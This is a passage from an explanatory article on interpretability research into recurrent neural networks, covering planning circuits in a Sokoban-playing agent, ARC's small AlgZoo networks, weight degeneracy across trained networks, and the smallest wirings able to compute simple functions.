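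The network has three recurrent layers, which update three times before every move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one value for every square of the board. The connections between channels form kernels, small blocks of weights that the network applies at every square. Setting a kernel to zero therefore cuts the same connections at every square and every time step.

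Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and classified 59 as "path channels", which represent future moves. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will later push a box to the right from that square. Some path channels predicted moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others 10 to 50 steps ahead. Of the other 37 channels, eight represented the next action, eight mainly marked the positions of targets, and 21 had no clear meaning.

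To test this classification, they erased the memory held in chosen channels by setting each channel's previous value to zero and recomputing it from the previous view of the board. This kept each channel's activity closer to normal than simple deletion would have.

| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
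| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The difference between the last two rows can't come from the number of channels. The network therefore relies heavily on information that the path channels carry from step to step. But this result doesn't show that the information is a plan, because the network might rely just as heavily on a record of past moves.

### Redirecting the agent

Taufeeque and colleagues next edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. They tested this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). The earlier study had estimated future moves with linear decoders, called probes.

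| What the experimenters edited | Moves redirected |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Activity along the box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Activity along the agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels feed almost directly into the output, so their high scores are weak evidence about planning. The result for box movements is much more informative, because if the network only needed the box-movement channels to keep functioning, deleting them would cause mistakes, but writing a new direction into them would not make the agent follow it.

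The scoring is lenient, however, because a move counts as redirected if the agent takes any of the alternative moves that the experimenters try. In the 2024 study, the box probe scored 82.5% by this rule but only 49.3% when the researchers averaged over the alternatives. Edits seemed to fail when they would have made the agent push a box into an obvious trap. The box channels' advantage over the box probe is also small relative to the margin of error, which is about two points on each score.

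For agent movements, the channels did much better than the probe, although the probe had predicted the agent's moves fairly well. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan but did not drive the agent's moves. They attribute the agent channels' modest score to moves in which the agent was pushing a box, because those channels have no effect then.

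### From a plan to the connections that build it

The experiments so far concern activity. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the kernels between path channels to find out how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a row and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push it right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the view of the board activates the "box right" channel at both ends of the route. At each update, one kernel then extends the activity one square to the right, and another extends it one square to the left.

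| Update | Active squares in the "box right" channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 6 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |

Negative signals from the box, the target and the walls stop the activity from spreading too far. Other "plan-extension kernels" carry activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the route turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route normally continues straight until something blocks it. If the route reaches a dead end, the kernels carry negative activity back along it and erase the last part. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, negative connections between their channels let the stronger route suppress the weaker one.

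This account makes specific predictions, and one test of them was an ordinary connection cut. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the intact network settled on one within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The account predicts this failure, but they demonstrated it on only one puzzle.

To test how the network erases dead ends, they took moves from 512 puzzles and turned negative activity positive wherever it seemed to be weakening a neighbouring part of the plan. This protected the neighbouring square in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels. They suggest that negative activity in short-term channels has other uses, such as suppressing competing routes. This is plausible, but they did not separate out those cases to check it.

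Another experiment tested two possible reasons why the agent usually takes the shorter route. The network might favour short routes as such, or it might choose whichever route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 moves long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter. The time needed to complete a route therefore matters more than its length.

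Changing the weights could also improve the network. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and it failed on a zig-zag puzzle when the board was larger than 15 × 15, because the activity faded before the route was complete. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve the puzzle on boards up to 25 × 25. This result is weaker evidence for the path channels' role, because strengthening only their kernels did not work as well.

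The account still does not explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no obvious reason. It also largely leaves out the cell state, a second memory that each layer keeps alongside its hidden state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%.

Whether the algorithm counts as search is also unsettled. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. The later work found competing routes, so the network meets part of the definition, but the strength of a route's activity does not measure the reward it would bring.

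### A much smaller network without a full explanation

*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not managed to fully explain the next largest network it studied closely, which has 432.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and reports the position of the second largest. It has 16 ReLU neurons and no biases:

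$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_{10}$$

The network has 16 input weights, 256 recurrent weights and 160 output weights. The position with the highest score is its answer, which is right 95.3% of the time when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution.

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. Testing the network on random examples also estimates its accuracy, but gives no reason for it. The more practical of ARC's two ways of judging an explanation is to compare the error of its estimate with the error of random testing that uses the same amount of computation.

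The stricter one, called surprise accounting, adds how surprising the explanation's facts are to how surprising the network's accuracy still is once we know them. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative, for example, adds one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

A network with two neurons and two inputs shows what success looks like. In this case the second largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, whose neurons, $p$ and $q$, both start at zero:

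$$p_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-p_{t-1}+q_{t-1}),\qquad q_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1}-q_{t-1}-x_t)$$

The score is $p-q$ for the first position and $q-p$ for the second.

After the network reads the first number, $x_0$, one neuron holds its size if $x_0$ is positive, and the other does if $x_0$ is negative. After the network reads the second number, $x_1$, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The two scores are therefore $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, and the higher score always belongs to the smaller number.

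The trained version is only slightly less accurate. By checking the signs and relative sizes of its weights, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. The checks added up to about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation needed to find the network.

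In the 432-parameter network, ARC found a pair of neurons that receive almost nothing from the other 14. With slightly idealised weights, they follow

$$n_2(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(n_2(t-1)+n_4(t-1)\big),\qquad n_4(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_t-n_2(t-1)-n_4(t-1)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the number that arrives at step $t$. The table shows their activity when the first three numbers are 1, 3 and 2.

| Step | Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Total |
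|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, neuron 4 holds any increase since then, and their total is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Three more neurons use these values, and two of them calculate what the largest number would be without one recent number. This is useful because the result changes only if the number left out was the largest, and it is then the second largest.

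ARC extended the idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. It also could not account for the errors introduced by treating weights as exactly 0, 1 or −1. It therefore had no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy and invited others to find one.

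Readers who took up the challenge found more of the structure. One closely predicted the activity of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest arrived. Another found that silencing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, and that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%.

Further analysis showed that the network's state follows a spiral. The state's place on the spiral represents the position of the second largest number. A shift in the state about a quarter the size of the spiral distinguishes trials where the largest number comes first from trials where it comes second. To meet ARC's standard, the readers would have to derive these patterns from the weights instead of observing them on examples.

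Lesions show that nearly every neuron in this network is necessary, but we learn very little about the algorithm from that. We also can't conclude that the Sokoban network is better understood just because its account is more complete. That account predicts how particular changes affect the agent, but it doesn't derive from the weights what share of puzzles the network solves, so it would fail ARC's test too. The Sokoban network is also easier to interpret in one respect, because many of its channels each represent a single direction of movement.

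### Would another network need the same connections?

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structures in four more Sokoban networks trained from different starting weights. All four had path channels and plan-extension kernels, and most showed the expected pattern of competition between directions. This is good evidence that networks of this design learn similar solutions. But all the networks used kernels that move information one square at a time, which may favour building routes square by square, so a different design might learn a different algorithm.

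Most recurrent networks lack such a constraint, and their weights can vary widely. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: remembering pulses, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing sine waves and tracking position. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks to about the same error.

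The numbering of units is arbitrary, so two networks can have the same wiring even if their weight matrices look different. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the difference between the recurrent matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ after finding the best match between their units:

$$d(W_1,W_2)=\min_P\big\|W_1-P^\top W_2P\big\|_F$$

Here $P$ renumbers the units of the second network, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The researchers also compared how the networks' states changed over time and how much their errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

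| What increases | State dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| How far training reshapes the network's internal activity | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Number of units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for using many connections or many modes | More alike | More alike | More alike |

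To get the result for network size, the researchers held the amount of internal reshaping constant, because larger networks otherwise tend to reshape their activity less.

As tasks get harder, a description of the dynamics should therefore apply to more networks, while a list of important weights should apply to fewer. But the evidence about critical connections is indirect, because the distance covers the whole weight matrix and two networks could differ mainly in weights that hardly affect the task. Cutting the matched connections in each pair of networks would test this.

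Networks with the same activity can depend on different connections. Suppose units 1 and 2 are always equally active during a task. Unit 3 could receive its input from unit 1 in one network and from unit 2 in another, and recordings from the two networks would be identical. Silencing unit 1 would remove unit 3's input only in the first network.

In *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, Zhang (2025) trained several "twins" to match a 200-unit network that had learned to make a decision after a delay. The twins reproduced its behaviour and the activity of every unit almost perfectly, but their connections differed greatly from the original's. When Zhang applied the same pattern of disturbance to the original and a twin, their activity diverged drastically.

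However, all the networks shared a simpler pattern of connectivity, which Zhang found by fitting small latent circuits like those of Langdon and Engel. Disturbances of activity aligned with this pattern had very similar effects in every network. Although the experiment did not involve cutting weights, it suggests that a finding about such a pattern may carry over to another network when a finding about single connections does not.

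### The smallest wirings that can do a task

Comparing trained networks can show that a connection is common, but not that every possible network needs it. Talpir and Schneidman (2026) came closer to testing whether a connection is necessary in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, where they tried every possible wiring of very small networks without self-connections. There are 64 such wirings for three neurons and 4,096 for four.

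The researchers trained every wiring on every function that turns a pattern of zeros and ones, with one digit per neuron, into a single zero or one. There are 256 such functions for three neurons and 65,536 for four. Each network ran for three steps, and they trained it from ten sets of starting weights for each function. They called a wiring a "minimal solver" if it learned a function perfectly and no wiring made by deleting some of its connections could.

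Minimal solvers often contained loops of two or three neurons. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that loops act as a short-term memory, keeping information available for further processing. Tests on larger networks support this. Networks without loops did poorly, and so did networks without three-neuron loops, even when their wiring let signals reach as many neurons as possible within three steps. Spreading the input more widely improved loop-free networks, but they still did worse than networks with loops.

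This still doesn't mean that every network needs the connections in a particular minimal solver. One function can have several minimal solvers, and a connection is unavoidable only if it appears in all of them, after accounting for different numberings of the neurons. A wiring that failed from ten starting points might have succeeded from an eleventh. The results also apply only to networks of a fixed size. With enough extra neurons, a feed-forward network can compute the same function without loops by copying the unrolled graph.

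Removing a connection before training also gives different evidence from cutting it afterwards. If a network can't learn a task without the connection, that is evidence that the task requires it in networks of that kind. But a trained network that fails after a cut may have learned to use a connection that another network could do without, as the decision-making networks did with their feedback connections.
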